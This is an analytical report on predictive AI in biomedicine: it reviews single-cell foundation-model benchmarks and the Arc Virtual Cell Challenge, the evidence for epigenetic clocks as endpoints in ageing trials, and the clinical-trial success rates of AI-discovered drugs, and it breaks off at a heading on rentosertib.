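Researchers usually train a single-cell foundation model on unperturbed cells first, because there are far more of them. They hide the activity of some genes in each cell, and the model learns to predict the missing values from the rest. It learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each gene or cell, and genes that behave alike get similar embeddings. Researchers then train the model further on perturbed cells. State, a model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, has a separate part for each stage. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), the first part learned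 from 167 million cells and the second from more than 100 million perturbed cells in 70 cell lines.

A weakness of the first stage is that it is hard to tell from data on unperturbed cells why two genes are active in the same cells. One gene may switch on the other, or a third gene may switch on both. The difference determines what happens when a drug blocks one of the genes.

### The simple baselines

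*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple methods. None of the seven models outperformed the simple methods.

One test used K562, a line of leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models had to predict the effects of pairs left out of their training. There were two baselines:

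- The no-change baseline predicts that the cells will look exactly like untreated cells.
- The additive baseline adds up the effects of the two single genes on a logarithmic scale. If raising gene A doubles the activity of gene X and raising gene B quadruples it, the prediction for the pair is an eightfold increase.

All seven models had larger errors than the additive baseline. They were also no better than the no-change baseline at finding pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their single effects, and a model could improve on the additive baseline only by predicting those differences.

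Another test asked about single genes that were missing from the training data. It also had two baselines:

- The mean baseline predicts the average response to all the perturbations in the training data, whatever the new gene is.
- The linear baseline describes each gene with a few numbers taken from the training data and fits a linear relationship between those numbers and the response.

The deep models did not consistently beat either baseline. The linear model improved when it used numbers from a Perturb-seq experiment in a different cell line, but numbers from models trained on unperturbed cells helped much less.

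Predicting the average sounds like giving up, but it is a hard baseline to beat. Many perturbations stress the cell and set off much the same response, which the average captures. A better model must also predict the part that is specific to each gene. Suppose that this part has size *s*, and that a model predicts a specific part of the same size which has a correlation of *r* with the true one. Then

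squared error of the model = 2(1 − *r*)*s*²

squared error of the average = *s*².

The model does better than the average only if *r* is above 0.5. With *r* = 0.4, its error is 20% larger than the average's. Multiplying the specific part of its prediction by 0.4 would make its error 16% smaller than the average's. So a model can do worse than the average because it predicts effects that are too large, even when it is partly right about which genes go up and which go down.

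### Six hundred models

Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, reached a more favourable conclusion after testing more than 600 models. In most of their tests, they predicted the effect of switching off a new gene by finding the genes in the training data with the most similar embeddings and averaging the responses to switching those genes off. This simple method let them compare many sources of embeddings on equal terms.

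They measured success against the average response and against experimental error, which is roughly how far a repeat of the same experiment would differ from the original:

share of the gap closed = (error of the average − error of the model) / (error of the average − experimental error).

In K562 cells, the best embedding closed 77% of the gap, a strong result for a gene the model had no perturbation data on. Performance varied between cell lines.

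The team works for GenBio AI, a company that builds biological foundation models, but its own models did not rank first. The ten best embeddings all came from existing biological knowledge, such as databases of protein interactions and written descriptions of what each gene does. Some models trained on single-cell data, including scGPT and GenBio's AIDO.Cell, clearly beat a basic statistical summary of the same kind of data. Others, including Geneformer, did worse than simply predicting the average response. More complex methods for turning embeddings into predictions, such as the diffusion methods used to generate images, did not beat averaging the nearest genes.

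### Why the answers differ

Dataset size explains part of the disagreement. When Cole and colleagues used the K562 data on gene pairs described above, they too found little benefit from foundation models. The differences appeared in a larger dataset with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. If a dataset covers only 100 genes, a new gene may have no close relative among them, so even a perfect measure of similarity would help little.

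The two teams also meant different things by "foundation model". Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested models trained on gene activity, while Cole's best results came from networks of known protein interactions, built from decades of laboratory work. The results are therefore consistent with prior knowledge helping a lot and training on millions of unperturbed cells helping only a little so far. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, similarly found that careful linear methods matched or beat foundation models at the easier task of recognising cell types.

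The choice of metric can change which prediction method ranks first. Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, predicted how one line of immune cells would respond to drugs whose chemical cores were missing from the training data. On a metric that used the same gene weights for every drug, a linear model came first of six methods. On a metric that gave more weight to the genes each drug actually changed, a deep model came first and the same linear model came fifth, ahead of only the baseline that predicts the average response. The second metric is closer to what a drug developer wants to know, but even on that metric the best model's error was only about 8% lower than the baseline's, so the dispute over which method is best is partly about small differences.

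Performance also depends on whether the gene, drug or cell line is new to the model. Cole and colleagues mostly predicted the effects of perturbing new genes in familiar cell lines. State was built mainly to predict a perturbation's effect in one cell line when researchers have already tested it in others. A model can then do quite well by copying the earlier results. The effects of new drugs seem harder to predict than those of new genes. On Tahoe-100M, Cole and colleagues found no embedding that convincingly beat simple baselines at predicting the size of the changes, though some were better at predicting which genes would change.

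### Moving further from the training data

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six prediction models and three baselines on new cell lines, donors, genes and compounds. It compared random test sets with sets chosen to differ from the training data.

On less familiar cell lines, overall correlation fell by only 3% on average, but there was 21% less overlap between the 50 genes predicted to change most and the 50 that actually did. In a test on new blood donors, every model had a correlation above 0.9 but an overlap of only about 0.35, so a researcher using the predictions to find drug targets would mostly be looking at the wrong genes.

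For new compounds, two of the methods predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the affected genes, but the predicted changes were less than 30% of the true size. Another baseline got the overall size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. More training data didn't always help. In a test in K562 cells, adding one dataset improved all six metrics on average, but adding another from the same original study made all six worse.

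### The 2025 challenge

The Arc Institute runs an annual Virtual Cell Challenge in which teams predict experimental results that it has kept secret. In 2025 the institute reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells. Teams received some of the results and predicted the others.

The institute scored the predictions on their average error across all genes, on how well teams identified the genes that changed, and on whether the prediction for a gene was closer to the true response for that gene than to the responses for other genes. On each metric, predicting the average response scored 0, as did anything worse, and a perfect prediction scored 1.

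This rule made the contest easy to game, as LaPierre explains in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*. Suppose that switching off gene A raises the activity of gene X by 1 unit and switching off gene B raises it by 0.1. A prediction of 1 for gene A is perfect, and it is 0.9 units closer to A's true effect than to B's. A prediction of 10 is far too high, but it is also 0.9 units closer to A's effect than to B's. Exaggerating therefore didn't lower the score on the third metric and often raised it. It made the average error much worse, but the score for that metric couldn't fall below 0. The winner's average error was more than 37 times that of the average response, and it was still the lowest in the top ten. Some entrants found that they could outscore the best models by transforming random data, according to *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025).

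The winning team, from the company BioMap, combined a foundation model with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene changed in the training data. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* quotes the team as finding that purely AI-based approaches "did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three metrics. LaPierre entered a simple regression that came 38th out of more than 1,200 entries, and found that it beat every deep learning method he had tried. The regression assumed that two genes with similar effects in published experiments would also have similar effects in stem cells.

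### The 2026 challenge

The 2026 contest was harder and the scoring was better. Teams had to predict the effects of reducing the expression of 300 genes in cell lines for which the institute released data only on untreated cells. They practiced on three lines and were scored on three others in the final test. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the contest was designed this way because many of the cells that matter most in medicine, such as rare cell types and diseased cells that don't survive in culture, are hard or impossible to perturb. A useful model therefore has to predict how these cells would respond using results from cells that researchers can perturb.

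Wang, Yuan and colleagues entered with an AI system that learned a stand-in for the official score. Their paper, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), reports that the final score was the average of six metrics, each scaled so that the average response scored 0 and a repeat of the real experiment scored 1. The median score on the practice leaderboard, which listed 1,458 teams, was 0.071, so the typical team was barely better than the average response.

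About 800 teams entered the final test. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the results and the winners' methods.

| Team | Score | Main data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina, a DNA sequencing company | 0.4399 | Its own atlas of perturbed cells from more than 200 cell lines | Statistical weighting of earlier experiments |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies | Separate predictions of direction, size and variation between cells |
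| X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | More than 37 million cells, partly its own | A foundation model combined with earlier experiments |

The winner therefore covered 44% of the distance between the average response and a repeat experiment. This isn't directly comparable to the 77% Cole and colleagues reported, because they used a single metric and had training data from the same cell line.

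All three teams started from measurements of the same perturbations in other cells. Public experiments already covered 277 of the 300 genes in K562 cells and 298 in two other lines. The teams' main task was to decide which earlier results to trust and how to adjust them. FlowState's second place shows that careful work on public data can compete with a large private collection, though Illumina's lead suggests better data helped a lot.

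The Arc Institute's analysis found that the models had mostly learned what cells have in common. When researchers reduce the activity of the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses have a similarity of 0.55, while the responses predicted by the ten best models on the practice lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. A real perturbation typically changed 22 to 44 genes in the practice lines, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, who advises the institute on AI, said the models don't yet add much to looking up the measured result in another cell line.

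That is a serious limitation for medicine, because a good drug often has to affect diseased cells and spare healthy ones. Larger and more varied datasets may help. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (October 2026) announced that several companies and US government agencies had committed $1.8 billion in funding, data and computing.

### From RNA to a patient

A score of 1 in the challenge would mean that the model was as good as a repeat of the experiment. It would still only predict RNA in a cultured cell line a few days after a perturbation. For that prediction to identify a treatment that helps patients, several more things must hold:

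1. The change in RNA must change the cell's proteins and behaviour. LaPierre points out that cells can compensate for a change in RNA at later stages, and that they can reach the same state by different routes.
2. A drug must have the same effect as the perturbation. CRISPRi reduces one gene's activity for days, while a drug may block part of a protein's function for a few hours and act on other proteins too.
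3. Cells in the patient must respond like the cultured line, despite their different surroundings.
4. The changed behaviour must matter to the disease, at the stage when patients get treated.
5. The drug must reach the right tissue for long enough at a dose the rest of the body can tolerate.
6. The benefit to patients must outweigh the harms.

A rough calculation shows how much these steps matter. Suppose the correlation across each of the six steps is 0.8, which is generous, and each step depends only on the one before. A perfect prediction of RNA would then have a correlation of 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, with clinical utility. If a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the real RNA changes, their correlation with clinical utility would be about 0.18. In the normal model of drug screening, picking the best of a million candidates with the perfect virtual cell would give an expected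 utility of about 1.3, about the same as picking the best of 1,000 with another proxy whose correlation with clinical utility was 0.4.

A virtual cell that simulates a laboratory experiment usually can't predict patients' results better than the experiment does. It makes the experiment cheaper, so developers can test more candidates, but this helps little if the experiment is a poor proxy. The exception would be a model that worked for diseased human cells that nobody can grow, which could have higher validity than any available cell culture. But these are the cells for which researchers have the fewest measurements to train or check a model, and for which copying the response of other cells is least likely to work.

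### Treatments that such models have chosen

The clearest prospective tests of virtual cells have been done only in cultured human cells. In 2023, Theodoris and colleagues used the model Geneformer to look for genes whose loss would make diseased heart muscle cells more like healthy ones. They knocked out two of the suggested genes in small pieces of heart tissue grown from stem cells with a disease-causing mutation, and the tissue contracted more strongly. In 2025, Google and Yale researchers used the model C2S-Scale to search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only when a low level of an immune signal was present. The search identified silmitasertib, and in a laboratory test on human cells, the drug and the signal together increased the relevant marker by about 50%. Both predictions were made before the experiments, so they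 are better evidence than a benchmark, but we can't tell from published successes how many other predictions failed. There seems to be no published case yet of a patient benefiting from a treatment selected using a virtual cell.

Some older studies tested the later steps using measured gene activity instead of a virtual cell's predictions. Theodoris and colleagues tested 1,595 compounds on human cells carrying a mutation that causes heart valve disease, and measured which ones brought gene activity closest to normal. The best, XCT790, also reduced valve disease in mice.

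In 2011, Dudley and colleagues compared gene activity in the guts of people with inflammatory bowel disease with the effects of 164 drugs on gene activity in cultured cells. The effects of topiramate, an epilepsy drug, looked like the reverse of the disease's, and the drug reduced bowel damage in rats. Crockett and colleagues then checked the medical records of people with the disease who had taken topiramate for other reasons. These patients had no fewer flare-ups than those who took comparable drugs. Records are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and the doses may have been wrong for the bowel. Still, the gene activity was measured rather than predicted, so a more accurate virtual cell would have chosen the same drug.

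## Epigenetic clocks as endpoints for longevity trials

Ageing takes decades, whereas the changes a virtual cell predicts take a few days. A good proxy for ageing would therefore save more time than almost any other proxy in medicine.

If a drug slowed ageing by 10%, people who took it for ten years would be biologically one year younger than without it. In later life the risk of death doubles about every eight years, so the drug would lower a person's risk of death by less than 1% after one year and by about 8% after ten.

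COSMOS, a US trial of multivitamins and cocoa extract, gives an idea of how large a trial of such a drug would have to be. It followed 21,442 people with an average age of 72 for a median of 3.6 years (Sesso, Rist et al., 2022, *Multivitamins in the prevention of cancer and cardiovascular disease*). The precision of its results implies that about 1% of participants died each year. In a similar population, a ten-year trial of the imaginary drug would need nearly 90,000 people to detect its effect on deaths reliably. A five-year trial would need almost a million, because the drug would have less time to work and fewer people would die.

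Longevity trials can be smaller if they count diseases as well as deaths. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would count heart disease, cancer, dementia and death together. Its planners expect to need about 3,000 people for six years. Six years is still a long wait, so many researchers hope for a blood test that could show within a year or two whether a drug slows ageing. Epigenetic clocks are the most popular candidates.

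### Building a clock

Cells attach chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, mostly where the base cytosine comes just before guanine. The human genome has about 28 million of these sites, according to *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)*. The tags help control which genes are active, and many sites gain or lose them with age. Laboratories usually measure between 450,000 and 850,000 sites in a blood sample. Each site's reading, from 0 to 1, is the share of DNA copies that carry the tag there.

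A clock is a weighted sum of these readings:

predicted age = *b*₀ + *b*₁*m*₁ + *b*₂*m*₂ + …

where *m* is the reading at a site and *b* is its weight. There are far more sites than people in any study, so researchers could easily find weights that fit their own data perfectly and fail on anyone else's. Penalised regression prevents this by choosing the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + *λ* × (*α* × Σ|*b*| + (1 − *α*) × Σ*b*²).

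The number *λ* sets how heavily the method penalises large weights, and *α* sets the balance between its two penalties. The first penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the second shares weight among sites that change together. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock kept 353 sites.

Later clocks use similar methods to predict something other than age. The details below come from *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) and *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging* (Waziry, Ryan and colleagues, 2023).

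| Clock | What researchers trained it to predict | Source of the target | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath | Age | Samples from 51 tissues and cell types | 353 |
| PhenoAge | Risk of death, estimated from age and nine blood measurements | 9,926 Americans, followed for up to 23 years | 513 |
| GrimAge | Risk of death, using methylation stand-ins for blood proteins and smoking | 2,356 Americans | 1,030 |
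| DunedinPACE | Speed of decline in 19 measures of blood chemistry and organ function | 817 New Zealanders examined four times between ages 26 and 45 | 173 |

The first three give an age in years. DunedinPACE gives a speed, where 1 means one year of biological ageing per calendar year.

### Why a perfect age clock would be useless

Horvath's clock predicts a person's age, and researchers who use it treat a prediction above her real age, such as 65 for a 60-year-old, as a sign that she is ageing fast. Any information the clock holds about health is therefore in its errors, which training it to predict age minimises. A clock that predicted age perfectly would give the same reading for a marathon runner and a heavy smoker who were both 60. No drug could change that reading, because it would always equal the person's real age.

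In 2019, Zhang and colleagues trained age clocks on more and more samples. As the clocks predicted age more accurately, the gap between predicted and real age became a weaker predictor of death. Much of an age clock's accuracy may also come from random changes in methylation, which build up steadily. Tong and colleagues estimated in 2024 that these changes could account for two-thirds to three-quarters of the accuracy of Horvath's clock.

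DunedinPACE avoids the problem because everyone in the New Zealand study was born within about a year of one another, so differences in age could not explain why some had declined faster.

### How well clocks predict death

The later clocks predict mortality. In the 2019 study that introduced GrimAge, Lu and colleagues found that among people of the same age, each extra year of GrimAge was associated with about a 10% higher death rate. For PhenoAge, the figure was about 4.5%. GrimAge also predicted coronary disease and cancer. These results make the clocks good markers of risk, but do not yet establish them as surrogate endpoints.

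Measurement error is large compared with most treatment effects. According to Borrus and colleagues, repeat tests of the same person with the original clocks typically differ by 0.9 to 2.4 years. Newer "PC" versions combine information from 78,464 sites so that errors at single sites matter less, and their repeat tests differ by 0.3 to 0.8 years. Errors average out over hundreds of trial participants, but if one person is tested before and after a year of taking a supplement, most of the difference between the results will be measurement error.

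Clocks also react to passing illness. Borrus and colleagues compared blood taken before major surgery with blood taken a day later, and found that at least four of 12 clocks had risen significantly. A rise of months in one day is too fast to be actual aging, and adjusting for the changed mix of blood cells removed about 77% of the typical rise.

### What randomised trials have found

Healthy adults in the CALERIE trial, with an average age of 38, aimed to eat 25% less for two years and managed about 12%. DO-HEALTH tested omega-3, vitamin D and home exercise, alone and combined, in people over 70. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* (Bischoff-Ferrari, Gängler and colleagues, 2025) reports clock measurements from DO-HEALTH's Swiss participants. *Effects of daily multivitamin-multimineral and cocoa extract supplementation on epigenetic aging clocks* (2026) reports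 the clock results from COSMOS. *Turning back time* (Johnson and Sinclair, 2026) describes a placebo-controlled trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide in people with HIV and excess abdominal fat.

The table shows how much each treatment changed the PC versions of PhenoAge and GrimAge, and the pace measured by DunedinPACE, compared with control.

| Treatment | People and length | PhenoAge, per year | GrimAge, per year | DunedinPACE |
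|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating less | 197, 2 years | No clear change | No clear change | 2–3% slower |
| Omega-3 | 777, 3 years | 0.08 years lower | No clear change | About 1% slower |
| Multivitamin | 958, 2 years | 0.21 years lower | 0.11 years lower | No clear change |
| Cocoa extract | 958, 2 years | 0.20 years higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Semaglutide | 84, 32 weeks | 3.7 years lower | 3.1 years lower | 9% slower |

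Most of these effects are tiny. In CALERIE, the two groups' changes in DunedinPACE overlapped by nearly 90%. The semaglutide effect is so large that, taken literally, it would mean patients taking the drug were growing younger, unless those on placebo were ageing several times faster than normal. It seems more likely that the drug reversed some of the effects that excess fat has on the blood.

The multivitamin result is weaker than it looks. The investigators tested two supplements on five clocks without correcting for the number of tests, and the *P* values for the two clocks that improved were 0.017 and 0.032. Changes in those two clocks had a correlation of 0.80, so the second result adds little evidence. The investigators partly attributed cocoa's apparent harm (*P* = 0.044) to the cocoa group happening to start with lower readings. If chance helps explain that result, the multivitamin's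 benefit warrants almost as much caution. Independent experts quoted in Nutrition Insight's *Daily multivitamins may slow biological aging, but experts are cautious* said that the benefit could be a coincidence or the result of correcting minor deficiencies.

Johnson and Sinclair list other treatments that had no detectable effect on epigenetic clocks, including rapamycin, nicotinamide riboside and senolytics (drugs meant to kill worn-out cells). Repeated plasmapheresis, which replaces the liquid part of the blood, made three clocks run faster. Johnson works for Tally Health, which sells epigenetic age tests.

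### When clocks disagree

In CALERIE, calorie restriction improved DunedinPACE but not PhenoAge or GrimAge. In COSMOS, a multivitamin improved PhenoAge and GrimAge but not DunedinPACE. A company choosing between the two treatments would therefore pick a different one depending on which clock it used. Researchers have suggested that DunedinPACE may suit the young adults in CALERIE better than the 70-year-olds in COSMOS because it was developed using data from people aged 26 to 45. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

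Measures of ageing in CALERIE conflict even more widely. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans* reports that dieters aged by 0.11 years per year, compared with 0.71 in the control group, by a formula based on ordinary clinical tests. But *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans, CALERIETM Trial Analysis* reports that dieting moved readings slightly towards older age at the methylation sites that change most reliably with age. Depending on the measure, the same two years of dieting almost stopped ageing, slowed it by 2–3%, did nothing or sped it up a little. The clinical formula probably exaggerates the effect, because weight loss improves many blood tests directly.

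Because there are many clocks, researchers can also report only the one that improved. Borrus and colleagues re-examined three small studies in which a single clock had improved. They calculated 11 other clocks for each study, and none improved significantly. In the study of folic acid and vitamin B12, ten of the 11 trended in the opposite direction. They recommend placing more trust in a result when several clocks agree, especially the less noisy ones and those based on mortality or the pace of aging.

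*Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) applied 16 clocks to 51 studies. DunedinPACE fell significantly in 16 of the studies and rose in one, while clocks trained to predict chronological age showed no clear direction of change. The main analysis compared people before and after treatment, without subtracting changes in a control group. Some of the researchers work for TruDiagnostic, a testing company that supplied part of the data.

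Agreement between clocks is good evidence that something in the blood has changed, but the clocks could all be wrong in the same way. Drugs that block TNF, an inflammatory signal, were among the treatments that changed the clocks most consistently. GrimAge2, an updated version of GrimAge, includes a methylation-based estimate of C-reactive protein. Ziltivekimab greatly lowered that protein in patients without preventing heart attacks or strokes. A similar drug might well lower GrimAge2 too, and so appear to treat ageing.

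### Could old blood samples validate a clock?

For a clock to be a valid surrogate, treatments that improve it more should also lengthen life or preserve health more, across many trials. Borrus and colleagues point out that nobody has definitively shown that any anti-ageing treatment extends human life, so there is no proven anti-ageing treatment to calibrate a clock against. But some treatments prolong life by preventing or controlling particular diseases, and a surrogate for death should reflect their effects.

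The scattered results so far are mixed. In SELECT, a trial of 17,604 people with heart disease and excess weight, semaglutide reduced deaths by 19%. If each year of GrimAge changes the death rate by 10%, the drop of three years in GrimAge in the HIV trial would predict a reduction of about 25%, which is fairly close. Antiretroviral drugs, which keep people with HIV alive, lowered both PhenoAge and GrimAge in 168 patients.

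Other effective treatments barely change the clocks. Pitavastatin prevents heart attacks and strokes in people with HIV. In a two-year study of 99 of them, it slowed DunedinPACE but didn't change GrimAge. Sehgal and colleagues found that quitting smoking, one of the best-documented ways to live longer, lowered only one of the five clocks they consider most reliable and relevant to health. Gastric bypass lowered none of the five, although people who have weight-loss surgery have lower death rates than similar people who don't. Some of these studies may have been too small or too short to detect an effect, and the patients often differed from those in the trials that counted deaths.

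COSMOS comes closer to a proper test, because the same trial measured both clocks and deaths. The hazard ratio for death was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08) with the multivitamin. *Effect of cocoa flavanol supplementation for the prevention of cardiovascular disease events* (Sesso, Manson and colleagues, 2022) reports a hazard ratio of 0.89 (0.77 to 1.03) with cocoa, which improved no clock. Cocoa also reduced cardiovascular deaths by 27%, though this was one of many secondary results. The multivitamin therefore did better on the clocks and cocoa did slightly better on deaths, but the intervals for death overlap almost completely.

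The investigators nevertheless concluded that their study supports using clocks as surrogates, because the clock effects were similar in size to the multivitamin's clinical benefits. COSMOS had too few deaths to support that conclusion. Based on the usual association between GrimAge and mortality, the multivitamin's effect on the clock after two years would correspond to about 2% fewer deaths. Detecting a reduction that small would require nearly 80,000 deaths, and COSMOS had roughly 740.

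Frozen blood from older trials of effective drugs could provide a much better test. The bone density analysis behind the FDA's recent decision used 14 or 15 trials for each type of fracture. A similar analysis of clocks might use 15 placebo-controlled trials of drugs with known effects on survival, and test blood from 400 people per group before and after treatment, for a total of 24,000 samples. At $300 per sample, the testing would cost about $7 million, far less than one large fracture trial.

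Nobody seems to have published such an analysis. One obstacle is that many trials stored only plasma or serum, the liquid part of the blood, and clocks need DNA from blood cells. The drugs in those trials also mostly treated one disease each, in people already at high risk, so a clock that predicted the benefit of statins at 65 might not predict the benefit of a drug that works in a new way and that healthy people start at 45.

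### Do methylation changes cause ageing?

A drug that reverses methylation changes is more likely to do some good if those changes help cause ageing. If they only accompany ageing, the drug could reset the clock without otherwise changing the body.

The best evidence that methylation plays a causal role comes from animals. In 2020, Lu and colleagues switched on three embryonic genes in the eyes of mice with damaged or ageing nerve cells. Methylation became more youthful and the mice regained some vision, but not when the researchers blocked enzymes that help remove methyl groups. This shows that some methylation changes matter in one kind of cell, but not that the sites measured by blood clocks play a causal role.

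A Mendelian randomization study cited by *Physiological health Age (PhysAge)* looked for methylation sites that affect lifespan or health, and found that no existing clock contained significantly more of them than expected by chance. The method is not very reliable here, because a genetic variant that changes methylation at a site may also affect a nearby gene directly. Still, most clock sites probably reflect ageing rather than cause it. Such a clock could work as a surrogate for treatments that slow the processes reflected in its sites, but fail for treatments that change methylation at the sites directly.

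### Proteins and walking speed

Proteins in the blood can also be used to measure ageing. In 2023, Oh and colleagues estimated the age of 11 organs in 5,676 people, using proteins that each come mainly from one organ. Nearly one person in five had an organ that looked much older than the rest of their body, and people with an old-looking heart were much more likely to develop heart failure. Organ-specific measures might show where a drug works, while a single score could miss an improvement in one organ if another declined. Protein clocks also suit old trials better, because many of them kept plasma. But they predict age, as Horvath's clock does, so they need the same validation against treatments.

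Tests of physical function, such as walking speed and the ability to get out of a chair, have a large advantage over any blood test. They are already close to being clinical endpoints because they directly measure how a person functions, and they also predict survival. In LIFE, a trial of an exercise programme in 1,635 inactive people aged 70 to 89, 30.1% of the exercise group lost the ability to walk 400 metres over an average of 2.6 years, compared with 35.5% of the control group. People would notice that benefit, and a trial that counted deaths would have to be much larger.

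Physical function is a less useful endpoint in healthy 50-year-olds, because few of them have trouble walking. Functional results can also disagree with those from a clock. In COSMOS, neither the multivitamin nor cocoa extract slowed the decline in physical performance over two years, according to *Effects of cocoa extract supplementation on physical performance measures*.

### What researchers and regulators accept

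The Biomarkers of Aging Consortium, a research group that tries to set common standards for the field, considers clocks promising but not yet validated. It wants researchers to test them the same way across many populations, and to establish that they respond to treatment, before anyone relies on them as surrogate endpoints. Sehgal and colleagues add that nobody has worked out how much a clock's reading must change to matter to a patient. Even Johnson and Sinclair, who are enthusiastic about clocks, accept that clocks are not validated clinical surrogates.

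Sceptics and enthusiasts disagree mainly about how much weight to give a lower clock reading for now. It seems reasonable to use several clocks in early trials to choose a dose or decide which drugs deserve a longer trial, provided the investigators name the clocks in advance. A lower reading should count for less if the drug mainly reduces inflammation or body fat, because it may then be a poor guide to the drug's effect on ageing in people without excess inflammation or fat.

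Neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency appears to have accepted an epigenetic clock as a surrogate endpoint. The FDA approves drugs for particular conditions and has no established route for drugs that treat ageing itself. In 2015, its officials were open to TAME's plan to count several diseases of old age together, an endpoint that would measure patients' health directly. A company that sought accelerated approval based on a clock would first have to explain why the agency should rely on that clock rather than the others.

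## How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Virtual cells and epigenetic clocks have barely begun to influence which treatments patients get. But companies have used other kinds of AI to find drugs for about a decade, and dozens of these drugs have entered human trials. If AI predicts human results better than older methods do, these drugs should succeed more often than drugs found without it.

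### What counts as AI-discovered

No regulator defines "AI-discovered drug". IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out that trial registries don't record whether anyone used AI to find a drug. Companies apply the label to three uses of AI, and a trial tests something different in each case.

AI can choose a drug's target, usually a protein to block, by searching published research and data on genes and diseases. A trial then tests the prediction that blocking this protein will help patients.

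AI can also design the molecule. The software predicts how tightly a compound will bind to its target, how the body will absorb it and whether it will be toxic. If an older drug has already shown that the target matters, a successful trial is evidence that the molecule was well designed, but little evidence of how well AI can model the disease.

The remaining job is to match an existing drug to a new disease. A trial of that match tests whether the AI has correctly linked the drug's effects to the disease. The drug's safety in people is often already known.

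Most of these drugs also had to pass the usual tests in cells and animals, so their record in trials partly reflects those older proxies.

### Success by phase

The most quoted figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Boston Consulting Group. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI, included all three kinds of discovery, and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the success rates. The table compares these rates with Chancellor's rates for the whole industry.

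| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 47% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | 28% |

Jayatunga and colleagues considered the 40% success rate similar to historical rates. The data company PitchBook compared it with an industry average of 29% and counted it as an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. With only ten drugs, the choice of baseline hardly matters, because even if AI made no difference and the true rate was 28%, at least four of the ten would succeed about 30% of the time.

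Chance alone probably doesn't explain the Phase I result. BioSpace puts the industry's success rate at 40–65%, and even at 65%, there would be 21 or more successes out of 24 only about 1% of the time. In a more recent comparison, Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for similar companies that didn't use AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II. This comparison is fairer because the companies are of similar size, but it again included few AI programmes, and too few had finished Phase III to analyse.

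Larger counts add little about efficacy. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 AI-enabled treatments at 63 companies. By December 2025, 60 had completed Phase I and only 8 had completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs. Jayatunga and colleagues had found ten with Phase II results two years earlier, which shows how much the totals depend on definitions.

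### Better molecules or easier drugs?

Phase I mainly tests the molecule, which can fail because it is toxic, breaks down too quickly or never reaches a useful level in the blood. AI is well placed to predict these properties because chemists have measured them for many thousands of compounds. Phase II is the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has far fewer past results to learn from. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore interprets the two rates as evidence that AI produces molecules with good drug-like properties but does not yet reduce the risk that acting on the target won't help patients.

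That interpretation is plausible, but AI companies may also have picked easier drugs. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues argue that most AI programmes use established biology and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems. Some of the drugs were not new. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* notes that existing drugs matched to new diseases dominated the AI pipeline before 2020. A drug that people have taken for years will usually pass another safety trial, whether or not AI suggested the new use.

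Choosing familiar targets should help in Phase II as well, since earlier drugs may have shown that acting on the target treats the disease. Roland reports that most of the AI programmes in his comparison designed a molecule for a known target. It is mildly discouraging if those programmes only match their peers in Phase II, unless their peers chose equally familiar targets.

The figures also depend on what companies disclose. Companies announce successes and start larger trials, but they can leave a failed drug listed as "ongoing" on their websites for months or drop it without an announcement. They can also stop developing a drug for commercial reasons, which makes it hard to say whether the drug failed.

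### Rentosertib

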